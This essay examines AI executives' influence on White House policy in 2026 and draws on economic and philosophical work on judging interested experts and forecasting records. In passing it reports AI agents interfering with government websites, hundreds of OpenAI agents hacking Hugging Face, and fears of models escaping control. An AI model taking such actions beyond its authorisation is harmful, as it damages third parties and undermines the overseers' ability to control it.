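After June, AI companies had more reason to comply with government requests. One person told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House" any more. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model because the government asked it to, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the framework created by the June order is now "voluntary" in name only. The argument is plausible, but OpenAI had supported the May order, according to Semafor's source, and might have agreed to a staged release without any threat. Its compliance alone therefore doesn't show whether it acted out of fear or agreement.

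The latest request concerns cryptography. In early December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on breaking codes and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. At the 3 December meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Two days later OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement, which did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

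If the newspaper's account is right, the agency got some of the precautions it wanted but not the pause. The companies may have taken these precautions on their own initiative, however, since misuse of the findings would hurt them too.

### Officials lose patience

Officials who had watched months of work collapse in one morning complained that AI chief executives disagree with one another and then call the president. In May, a government official told Axios that "everyone hates each other in the political tech space." White House aides also told The Wall Street Journal that AI executives sent mixed messages, and cited the September calls for a slowdown as an example.

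The executives can also fairly complain that policy was inconsistent. In less than a month the administration cancelled an order, signed most of it, and then used export controls to do what the order had said it would not do. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) calls the period "a blur of zigs and zags" and argues that the crackdown gave foreign customers a reason not to depend on American AI. Two officials described a West Wing divided into three camps, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026). An executive who calls the president may simply have concluded that agreements with his staff do not hold.

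At first, impatience did the companies little harm. Gold (2026), in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings*, predicted that the chief executives arriving for the September lunch would get a celebration rather than a reprimand, and they did. Washington became more critical afterwards. The Federal Trade Commission said it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers. When Anthropic disclosed in October that its AI agents had interfered with government websites, the White House replied that telling the government was "not optional". Members of Congress from both parties were also complaining.

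Trump also announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which would put the deadline around the start of February 2027. The force will consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies. If Trump waits for the report, this wider consultation could make policy depend less on whoever spoke to him last.

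### Is it easier to block than to obtain?

On a first count, access in 2026 worked better for stopping policies than for creating them. Sacks delayed an order, and Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk apparently stopped a standards body. Hassabis didn't get the institution he wanted, and Amodei didn't get a slowdown. This is unsurprising, because creating an institution takes a text, a budget and the agreement of several departments, while an executive can prevent one just by making the president hesitate.

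But those who blocked things were also asking Trump for what he already preferred. A few cases are more informative because the two explanations predict different results. On 12 June Anthropic tried to block something the administration wanted, and a flurry of calls to the White House achieved nothing. In late 2025, by contrast, Huang obtained permission to sell H200 chips in China. Both results fit Trump's preferences but not a general advantage for blockers. That advantage may still exist, but in these cases it seems to matter less than whether the president likes the request.

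The Amazon episode doesn't fit neatly into either category. Jassy's company supplied technical information, and the government acted on it against another company. The published accounts don't show that Jassy asked for the models to be made unavailable, and Amazon stood to lose because it had invested heavily in Anthropic. This looks more like information capture in the broad sense, though possibly nobody intended the result. The episode also suggests a risk in Wagner's idea of setting companies against one another, which works only if officials can judge the information they receive. In June, even the experts disagreed about whether there was a serious problem.

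Blocking is probably overrepresented in the record as well, because a cancelled ceremony makes news around the world, but few people hear about it when an executive persuades an aide to add a helpful clause to a draft.

The clearest example of personal influence in 2026 is Sacks, an investor and adviser who also doesn't run a frontier AI company. The leaders of those companies were divided on nearly every question, and Trump cancelled an order at the last minute even though OpenAI, which had access and had made donations, supported it.

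### Rules and the pace of development

None of these decisions legally limited how fast a company could improve its models. The May draft concerned the release of models, so a developer could have kept training its next model while officials examined the last one. Cutting the window from 90 days to 30 shortened the wait for each model by at most 60 days, and only for companies that participated.

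The June export order had a larger immediate effect than any of the voluntary schemes, since it took two leading models off the market for 18 days. It may also have slowed Anthropic's research, because foreign employees lost access too, but the size of any slowdown is not public. Trump's refusal to support pacing could matter more in the long run than the order or the schemes. If companies will slow down only when their rivals must do the same, his refusal removed the most obvious way to arrange a slowdown. Whether Huang or Zuckerberg caused that refusal is much less certain, since Trump's own aides had little success persuading him that AI has serious downsides.

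Company leaders can change the pace more directly by running their companies differently. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, though no federal rule required it to. Altman said the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model", CityNews reports. The requests to Washington had produced a page of promises, while OpenAI's decision affected a model within a day, although one company's restraint does not slow the others.

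Policy had a clearer effect on which dangers people test for. The June order's classified tests measure hacking ability. The accord adds biological and chemical threats, but its list of risk areas doesn't include recursive self-improvement, the process that Amodei's proposed waiting period would govern. The emphasis on hacking reflects what officials had seen. Mythos alarmed them in the spring, and in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents acted together to hack the AI company Hugging Face, which deepened their fear of models escaping control. Anthropic's disclosure of what Mythos could do seems to have influenced the White House more than Amodei's later argument for a slowdown, perhaps because officials could picture an attack on a bank more easily than an AI system building its successor.

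## How to reason from the word of an interested expert

Officials such as Jay Clayton can't easily test an unreleased model, so they must decide how far to believe people who can test it but have money at stake. Economists and philosophers have studied this problem for decades. Few had AI in mind, but their work helps identify what an official should find out about a speaker before acting on a warning or a reassurance.

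### Talk that costs nothing

Much of what a company leader tells a president is cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker gives up nothing to make and the listener cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a listener can learn from such talk. In its model, someone with private information sends a message to someone else, who then makes a decision that affects them both.

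Suppose that danger runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely beforehand, and that an official wants the strictness of the rules to match it. A company leader knows the true level but always wants rules 10 points stricter than that. Each loses by the square of the distance between the actual rules and the rules they want. If the official took the leader's figures at face value, the leader would say 60 when the truth was 50. If the official knew this and subtracted 10, the leader would say 70 instead, so the official can't rely on any precise figure the leader gives.

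The leader can truthfully report a rough category by saying whether the danger is below 30 or above it. The official then sets the rules at the middle of that range, which is 15 for "below" and 65 for "above". If the danger is exactly 30, the leader wants rules of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. At lower levels the leader prefers 15, and at higher levels 65, so lying gains nothing. Three categories would not work with a gap of 10 points. Seven would work with a gap of one point, but with a gap of 25 or more the leader can't convey anything.

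Communication improves as the interests of speaker and listener converge. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes: a speaker can reveal everything to a listener who shares their interests, but nothing useful to one whose interests are directly opposed. AI leaders are in between. None of them wants a catastrophe, but they may want more or less regulation than the public would if it knew what they know. An official should therefore trust the general message of a leader's warning more than any percentage attached to it.

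Some statements are more than cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a scale that runs from cheap talk to information that people can withhold but not falsify. If Anthropic says that a model can break into a certain kind of network, officials can ask for a demonstration, but they can't check a leader's prediction of how China would respond to a slowdown in the same way.

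### Advice against the adviser's interest

The political scientist Randall Calvert argued in 1985 that a rational decision-maker may do better to consult an adviser who already shares her leanings than a neutral one. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, explains that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts the decision-maker to harm in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. If an adviser who likes nearly every project recommends dropping one, that project is probably very bad.

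Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, built a game on this idea, which I illustrate here with made-up figures. An official is considering a project that is worth 2 to her on average but could be worth anything from −8 to 12. An enthusiast, who would gain 6 more from it than she would, advises against it only if she stands to lose more than 6. This happens 10% of the time, and his advice then spares her an average loss of 7. An adviser who shares her leanings advises against it whenever she would lose anything, which happens 40% of the time and spares her an average loss of 4. The enthusiast's "no" is stronger evidence against the project, but consulting him is worth only 0.7 to her (10% of 7), compared with 1.6 for the like-minded adviser (40% of 4).

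This result applies to AI. A leader who profits from fast development and still warns the president deserves close attention. But officials can learn little from the same leader's usual encouragement, and they can't count on him to mention moderate problems.

People find this kind of reasoning hard. In *Audi Alteram Partem*, Montanari and Nunnari (2024) asked 201 Americans to guess the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. In one version of the game, eight of the ten balls were blue. Before guessing, each person could consult one of two experts. The "blue" expert always recognised a blue ball but also called 70% of red balls blue, so if he said "red", the ball was certainly red. The "red" expert always recognised a red ball and called only 30% of blue balls red. But because blue balls were so common, most of the balls he called red were actually blue, so a sensible player would guess blue whatever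 he said. Participants still consulted him about three-quarters of the time, and on average they guessed worse than if they had ignored the experts and always guessed blue. An official who just looks for the most reliable source could make the same mistake.

### A worked example

The strength of a warning as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not. The listener multiplies their prior odds of danger by this ratio.

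Suppose an official starts with a probability of 0.3 that a new type of model is seriously dangerous. She consults an insider who gains from reassuring her, perhaps because his company wants to release such a model soon. He warns her with probability 0.4 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it is not. In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 300, and he would warn her in 120 of those and in 35 of the other 700. Of his 155 warnings, 120 would be correct, so a warning should raise her probability to about 0.77. His reassurance should lower it only to about 0.21, because he would usually reassure her whether or not the danger was real.

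A second insider gains from raising alarm, perhaps because strict rules would hurt his rivals. He warns with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.4 if it is not. His warning is only twice as likely if the danger is real, so it raises the probability of danger from 0.3 to about 0.46.

| What the official hears | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A warning from the insider who gains from reassurance | 8 | 0.77 |
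| A reassurance from him | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| A warning from the insider who gains from alarm | 2 | 0.46 |
| A reassurance from him | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Both, each saying what suits him | 1.26 | 0.35 |
| Five independent warnings from people who gain from alarm | 32 | 0.93 |
| Five copies of one such warning | 2 | 0.46 |

The figures are invented, but they show that the direction of a speaker's interest and the independence of the witnesses can matter more than how many people speak or how sure they sound. One warning from the first insider counts as much as three independent warnings from people like the second, since 2 × 2 × 2 is 8. The fifth row resembles the public quarrel of autumn 2026. If Amodei gains from alarm and Zuckerberg from reassurance, their disagreement should hardly change anyone's mind, though their reasons might.

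Independence is usually a matter of degree. If the speakers have partly influenced one another, so that each of the four later warnings multiplies the odds by 1.2 instead of 2, five warnings give a probability of about 0.64.

The number of insiders who don't warn matters too. Suppose an official asks ten independent insiders who gain from alarm, and five warn while five reassure. She should have expected about eight warnings if the danger were real and four if it were not, so her probability that the danger is real should fall to about 0.05. So it matters that VandeHei and Allen did not say how many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' models were unsafe. Silence is weaker evidence than a reassurance, since employees may keep quiet to protect their jobs.

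It can also be hard to tell what a leader stands to gain from. When Sacks accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, he assumes that Amodei gains from alarm. But alarm could also frighten away Amodei's shareholders and customers, and in June the government took two of his company's models off the market because it thought they were dangerous. My guess is that Anthropic gains somewhat from alarm about AI in general and loses from alarm about its own products. If so, an admission by Anthropic that a Claude model misbehaved is stronger evidence than an essay by Amodei about the risks of AI.

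### Advisers with opposing interests

Wagner suggested getting rival companies to expose one another's omissions. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when this works, assuming the decision-maker can verify the information the parties supply.

Sometimes an official can work out what a company is withholding without a rival to reveal it. Suppose that every laboratory has run the same safety test and the official knows this. The laboratory with the best score publishes it. The official then assumes that the silent ones did worse, so the next best publishes its score too. This continues until only the worst is left, and the official can infer from its silence that it did worst. This works only if the official knows that the test exists and what the companies want. At the White House lunch in September, officials could infer nothing from Amodei's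 silence about the incidents on government websites if they did not know that there had been any.

Milgrom and Roberts found that when officials are badly informed or easily misled, competition between interested parties does not generally make up for it, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. AI companies' interests are opposed on export controls, for example, but much less so on matters that would embarrass all of them, such as weak security.

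In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) studied a decision-maker who consults two experts but can't verify what they say. Both experts know the same facts, and the second hears the first's advice before speaking. If both are biased in the same direction, the decision-maker does just as well by listening only to the less biased one. If their biases are opposed, consulting both helps unless both are extremists, in which case the decision-maker learns nothing from either.

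On this model, Trump would learn no more from Huang and Zuckerberg together than from the less biased of the two. That slightly overstates the case, because Zuckerberg has seen AI models that Huang hasn't, but hearing both is a poor substitute for hearing someone with the opposite interest. Krishna and Morgan also note that two experts are surely better than one if neither knows that the decision-maker is consulting the other. Questioning the chief executives separately, without telling them who else has been consulted, might therefore reveal more than questioning them together.

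Adding a trustworthy adviser can even backfire. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a politically aligned adviser and a more biased but better-informed one. If the better-informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader may have to exclude the aligned one to keep the better-informed one truthful. A White House that wants candour from AI companies may therefore have to consider who else it consults.

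### Signals that cost something

Speakers can also make themselves believable by making a sacrifice that would be too great for anyone who did not mean what they said. Economists call this a costly signal. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the classic account, is about employers who can't tell good workers from poor ones.

In Spence's simplest example, good workers produce 2 and poor ones produce 1. A unit of education costs a good worker 0.5 and a poor worker 1, and teaches neither anything useful. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Good workers get the education because they spend 0.75 to gain 1. Poor workers don't, because they would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain. Employers can therefore use education to tell the two groups apart. If it cost both groups the same, employers would learn nothing from it, however expensive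 it was.

An official judging a sacrifice should therefore ask whether someone insincere would have found the same act less worthwhile, as well as how large it was. A company loses very little by delaying a model that isn't ready, and a delay that wins good publicity may be a smaller sacrifice than it seems. Resignations and delayed models can pass this test, but passing it shows at most that people believe what they say.

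### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

These models take the speaker's reliability as known. In practice an outsider has to estimate it, often without being able to follow the technical argument. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman discusses five sources of evidence such a person can use when two experts disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals by people in the field, interests and biases, and track records.

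Goldman counts someone as an expert on a subject only if they hold a substantial body of true beliefs about it and can use these to answer new questions. Company leaders and their researchers easily meet this standard on what models can do, but nobody has clearly met it on the probability of an AI catastrophe.

An outsider who can't assess two experts' arguments directly can still watch how they respond to each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns that speed and polish are poor guides, since skilled debaters have both. His warning applies especially to chief executives, who spend much of their time persuading investors. If officials ask Amodei and Huang to respond to each other, they should therefore ask for written responses, so they can see which points go unanswered.

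Agreement from other experts is weaker evidence than it looks. Goldman shows why with the same kind of likelihood ratio as in the example above. Suppose a researcher repeats the chief executive's opinion 80% of the time, whether or not it is correct. The researcher's agreement then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.8, which is 1, so it adds nothing. The same is true if the researcher repeats it 40% of the time. Agreement adds weight only if the researcher is more likely to agree with the chief executive's opinion when it is correct than when it is wrong. That could happen because the researcher ran separate tests, or looked hard for flaws in the chief executive's reasoning and found none. The weight Newsom should have given the AI company employees who urged him to sign SB 1047 therefore depended on how many of them had formed their opinions independently.

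Credentials are mostly a form of agreement, because they show that established people in a field approved of someone's training or work. Demis Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, which is excellent evidence that he understands AI and its scientific uses. It is much weaker evidence that he can judge whether an industry-funded standards body would work. Lawyers and former regulators are among the people who could assess his judgement on that, but few of them have seen an unreleased model.

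Goldman thinks an outsider with nothing else to go on should trust an unbiased expert over a biased one. Outsiders rarely have this choice in AI, because academics may depend on company grants and safety organisations raise money by warning of danger. Goldman also describes a bias that affects a whole research community, when its members habitually exaggerate their findings to outsiders to attract funds. If people in AI exaggerate how fast the field is progressing, asking more of them won't correct the error.

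Track records may be the best evidence of the five, because an outsider who couldn't have made an expert's predictions can often check them later. Few people today could predict an eclipse in the year 2130, but anyone in the right town that day will be able to see whether it happens. Predictions about what AI models will be able to do next year can be checked in the same way, and forecasters have built up a record on them. But a good record on capabilities doesn't automatically make someone reliable about harm or politics.

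Some philosophers doubt that any of this helps much. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that novices who try to judge the reliability of disagreeing experts won't reliably arrive at better-justified beliefs. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* contends that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. These are reasons for modesty, but officials can't suspend judgement, because leaving AI unregulated is also a decision. They can at least avoid clear mistakes, such as counting one opinion repeated by five people as five independent opinions.

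### Who joins and who founds

Insiders may agree with one another because they already held the same views when they joined. People who think AI is overrated rarely apply to a frontier AI company. Suppose that 20% of qualified researchers already believe that AI could be catastrophic, and that a company attracts so many of them that they make up 80% of its staff. A poll of the staff would find 80% support for this belief whether it was true or false, so the result would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and provide no evidence about the danger.

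A more useful question would be how people's opinions changed after they joined and saw unreleased models. If both worriers and sceptics became more worried, it would be hard to attribute the change to recruitment. Departures complicate the comparison, though, because those who become most alarmed may resign, and so may those who decide that the fears are silly. The staff may still be right, since they may have joined early because they understood early where the technology was going.

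Colleagues at an AI company read the same internal documents, eat lunch together and hear the same chief executive explain what the company is for. Goldman points out that two people in one field often share an influence even if neither has influenced the other. People who change companies carry these influences with them, so an Anthropic researcher and an OpenAI researcher are not necessarily independent witnesses. Their reports are better evidence if they disagree about strategy but describe the same behaviour in different models.

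Founders are even more strongly selected for optimism, because someone who doubted that a new AI company would succeed would probably not have started one. In a survey of 2,994 American entrepreneurs by Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), 81% put their chances of success at seven in ten or better, and a third said they were certain to succeed.

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested whether such confidence leads people into bad gambles in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). Players decided, without consulting one another, whether to enter a market with room for only a few of them. The highest-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. The ranking was random in some rounds and in others depended on how well players did on puzzles or trivia questions that they would answer later.

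In an experiment by Camerer and Lovallo, more people entered a market when their ranking depended on skill rather than chance, and they earned less. The effect was stronger when recruiters had said beforehand that people who were good at sports or current events might do well. Those volunteers were confident of their own knowledge but seemed to forget that the others had volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference group neglect.

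The game involved students and small sums, whereas the founders of AI companies have succeeded at very hard things, but they could easily make a similar error. A founder may be right that his team is unusually careful and talented, but forget that his rivals have recruited equally good people who believe the same about themselves. That would distort his judgement about whether his company can safely stay ahead more than his judgement about whether AI is dangerous. It could also make him overestimate how powerful his technology will become, which would exaggerate both the promised benefits and the feared harms.

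### What happens when advisers admit a conflict

A common remedy for biased advice is to make advisers disclose their interests. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They let students look briefly at several jars of coins from a distance and asked them to guess the value of the coins in each. Other students, who could examine the jars closely, advised them. The guessers earned more when their guesses were accurate, as did some advisers, but other advisers earned more when the guesses were high. Half of the guessers whose advisers were paid for high guesses knew about this incentive.

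| Advisers' incentive | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Guessers who knew of the conflict discounted the advice by about $6, compared with a little over $3 for those who didn't. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the guessers who knew still made higher estimates and larger errors. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, and may also have expected the guessers to discount their advice.

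The same three researchers found a similar pattern in 2011 with advice about house prices. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when they could decide in private. An official who gives a chief executive an answer over dinner may feel similar pressure.

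Robertson's *Biased Advice* concludes that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest may help when the adviser knows only a little more than the layperson, but may do harm when the gap is large. Disclosure may also hurt people who receive sound advice from a conflicted adviser, because they discount it anyway. How well laypeople did depended most on whether they also had an unbiased adviser, although they were poor at judging when they needed one.

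The size of the audience also matters. Carnegie Mellon University's *Sound Advice* describes experiments by Sah and Loewenstein in which conflicted advisers gave more biased advice to several people than to one. Those advising one person were more biased when they didn't know that person's name. A leader who exaggerates in a television interview might therefore be more careful with an official he knows, though on television he also risks public correction.

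These experiments apply only partly to AI. The students met as strangers, played for small amounts and had one obvious motive. Amodei and Huang have mixed motives, deal with the same officials repeatedly and could lose credibility. The most transferable finding is that people adjust too little even when they know about a conflict of interest. Officials in Washington know that Huang sells chips, but they may still not discount his opinions enough. Robertson's warning is also relevant because AI companies have much more expertise than officials.

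### What sponsorship does to drug research

Medicine offers better evidence about professionals with serious money at stake. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those funded by drug companies. Because unfavourable conclusions were so rare in company-funded studies, they deserved more attention than favourable ones, like a warning from the first insider.

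A single comparison of this kind can exaggerate the effect of funding. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues combined many such comparisons in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review of 75 papers for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence. The papers compared studies of drugs and medical devices by source of funding. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often.

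The sponsored studies scored no worse on the usual measures of quality, and somewhat better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment). The bias probably came from decisions those measures don't cover, such as which rival drug to test against, at what dose, and which results to publish. Part of the difference may not be bias, since companies may pay for large trials only when they already expect a drug to work.

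AI companies make similar choices when they test their own models. They choose the tests, decide how hard to try to make a model misbehave, and write the summary. A reader who finds no fault in a published test still doesn't know which tests the company left out. If anything, drug companies have less freedom, because regulators require trials before approving a drug, and many trials must be publicly registered before they start. But an AI company that wants officials to take its warnings seriously may gain from an alarming result, which a drug company almost never does. The medical figures therefore can't show which way a company's AI safety research is biased, and an official would have to ask which result the company wanted from each test.

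## How insiders' forecasts compare with outsiders' and with events

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence an outsider has about that expert. AI leaders make bold predictions in public, and the dates for many of them have now passed. But many of these predictions are too vague to check, and the ones people remember are not a fair sample.

### What makes a forecast checkable

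To score a forecast, one has to know what it says will happen, by when, and what would count as its happening. In January 2025 Altman wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The date is clear, but "might" is compatible with any result, and he didn't say how many companies or how large a change. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a longstanding critic of the industry, did better in 2022, when he offered Musk a bet of $100,000. Marcus wagered that by the end of 2029 no AI would manage three of five tasks, which included cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. People may quarrel over what counts as competent cooking, but they should be able to tell who won. (AI models already convert proofs.)

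A single word can decide how a well-made forecasting question resolves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later the Commerce Department issued the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released both models, so it did not restrict their "initial" release.

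People also tend to remember the forecasts that missed. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisits a forecast of Amodei's that the blogger had put in his calendar a year earlier because he suspected it would make him laugh. Few people do this with modest forecasts. Hedges also tend to disappear when forecasts are repeated. Amodei had said that AI "may" be writing essentially all code within a year, but the caption to his photograph in Fore's *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (2025) changed "may" to "will".

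Over about twenty years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts most in demand with the media were less accurate and more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. This finding applies only loosely to Amodei and Altman, who are famous for what they built rather than for their predictions. But journalists repeat the two men's boldest statements, so the forecasts of theirs that reach the public are probably less accurate than their average forecast.

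### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei made the forecast in the blogger's calendar on 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He thought AI would be writing "90% of the code" in three to six months, and might be writing "essentially all" of it in twelve months. That makes the deadlines September 2025 and March 2026. He didn't say whose code he meant, or how to count code that a person and a model write together.

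If he meant everyone's code, as Fore assumed, he was wrong. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, gives figures of about 25% for Google in late 2024 and 30% for Microsoft in mid-2025, and firms that don't sell AI were probably further behind. The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the forecast after six months, and Claude gave it an F. The grade adds little, because Claude had no better figures than anyone else.

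If he meant Anthropic's code, he came close. In October 2025 he said that AI was writing 90% of it. AI Productivity reports that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, concluded that the share was "probably closer to 90% than 50%" on a generous count that includes any code AI helped write. One objection to this charitable reading, from the discussion under *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, is that building AI is harder than most programming, so if models wrote 90% of the world's code, one would expect a smaller share at Anthropic. But Anthropic's engineers get the newest models first and have strong reasons to use them.

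Neither reading shows how much of the work AI was doing, since a model can write 90% of the code while engineers decide what all of it should do. By October 2026 AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Daring Fireball's judgement that Amodei was wrong mainly in being too facile seems fair. He predicted the direction correctly but expected the change too soon, perhaps by a year or more for the large technology firms. Dismissing his forecast would have left officials unprepared in 2026, though planning for mass unemployment among programmers in 2025 would have been premature.

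### Other claims with dates

A few other well-known claims are specific enough to score, at least roughly:

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | Text alone will never teach a model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | None | Wrong |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 and within two years | April 2026 | Wrong |
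| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI that matches Nobel prizewinners in most disciplines | Early 2027 | Partly met, still open |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can work out new insights, likely in 2026 | End of 2026 | Right |

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made his claim on a podcast, so insiders can also be confidently sceptical of AI. Chatbots were answering questions like his by the following year.

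Whether Musk's claim was right depends on what "smarter" means. By his deadline, models had overtaken nearly everyone at some tasks, but they probably weren't smarter than the smartest human in general, because six months later Google DeepMind's engineers still needed to steer 88% of the changes AI made.

Altman was right by a wide margin. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. But he deserves only some of the credit as a forecaster, because his forecast was partly an announcement. He runs the company and could see what its researchers were working on when he wrote. Insiders should do well at this kind of prediction, and listeners can learn a lot from it when it covers only the few months for which insiders have a head start.

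Anthropic made its forecast in its submission on the AI Action Plan, so it meant officials to act on it. The submission described "powerful AI" that would have Nobel-level ability in most fields, operate any computer interface a person can, work on a task for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory and factory equipment through digital connections. The forecast has come true in mathematics, where AI was behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November as well as OpenAI's results. On long tasks, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests models, that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure.

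Whether the forecast proves correct will probably depend on the words "most disciplines". A computer can check a proof in seconds, but a biologist may need months to test a model's idea about a disease. Progress in mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to progress in other disciplines, and the forecast could still prove wrong as worded.

These four claims are too few to show who forecasts better, and because they are famous, they may not be representative. The insiders erred in both directions, which suggests that they don't simply exaggerate.

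### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Tournaments allow a fairer comparison because the organisers set the questions in advance and ask everyone the same ones. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. The two groups spent four months explaining their reasons to each other, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

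Thirty-eight of the 172 questions had answers by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
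| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated all four results, but the experts came closer each time. On each question, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The questions weren't independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and this raised all four results. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this overstates the evidence, which is probably much closer in strength to that of a single question.

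The tournament's climate questions suggest another reason for caution, because on these the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists generally expect technology to advance quickly, and the AI specialists happened to work on one that did.

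Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, so an official who hears several forecasts would usually do better to use the middle one than the one from whoever seems most impressive.

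"Domain experts" here means people who specialise in a subject, not specifically staff of frontier AI companies. The result is therefore evidence for the value of knowing the field, but much weaker evidence about the value of having seen an unreleased model.

### Whether forecasting skill carries over to AI risk

Some AI researchers think the superforecasters' opinions on AI risk should count for very little. Superforecasters earned the name by doing well on short-term questions, often about geopolitics. Critics who have talked to them complain that many know little about AI and argue mainly from how rarely new technologies have caused disasters. That history is the wrong guide if AI is more like a new species than a new kind of engine. The superforecasters' poor forecasts about AI benchmarks strengthen the complaint.

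The superforecasters' defenders reply that AI specialists have no track record on the relevant questions either. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends on technical progress, but also on how quickly businesses adopt it, what governments forbid and how rival states behave. Someone who is good at predicting technical progress may still be poor at predicting the other three.

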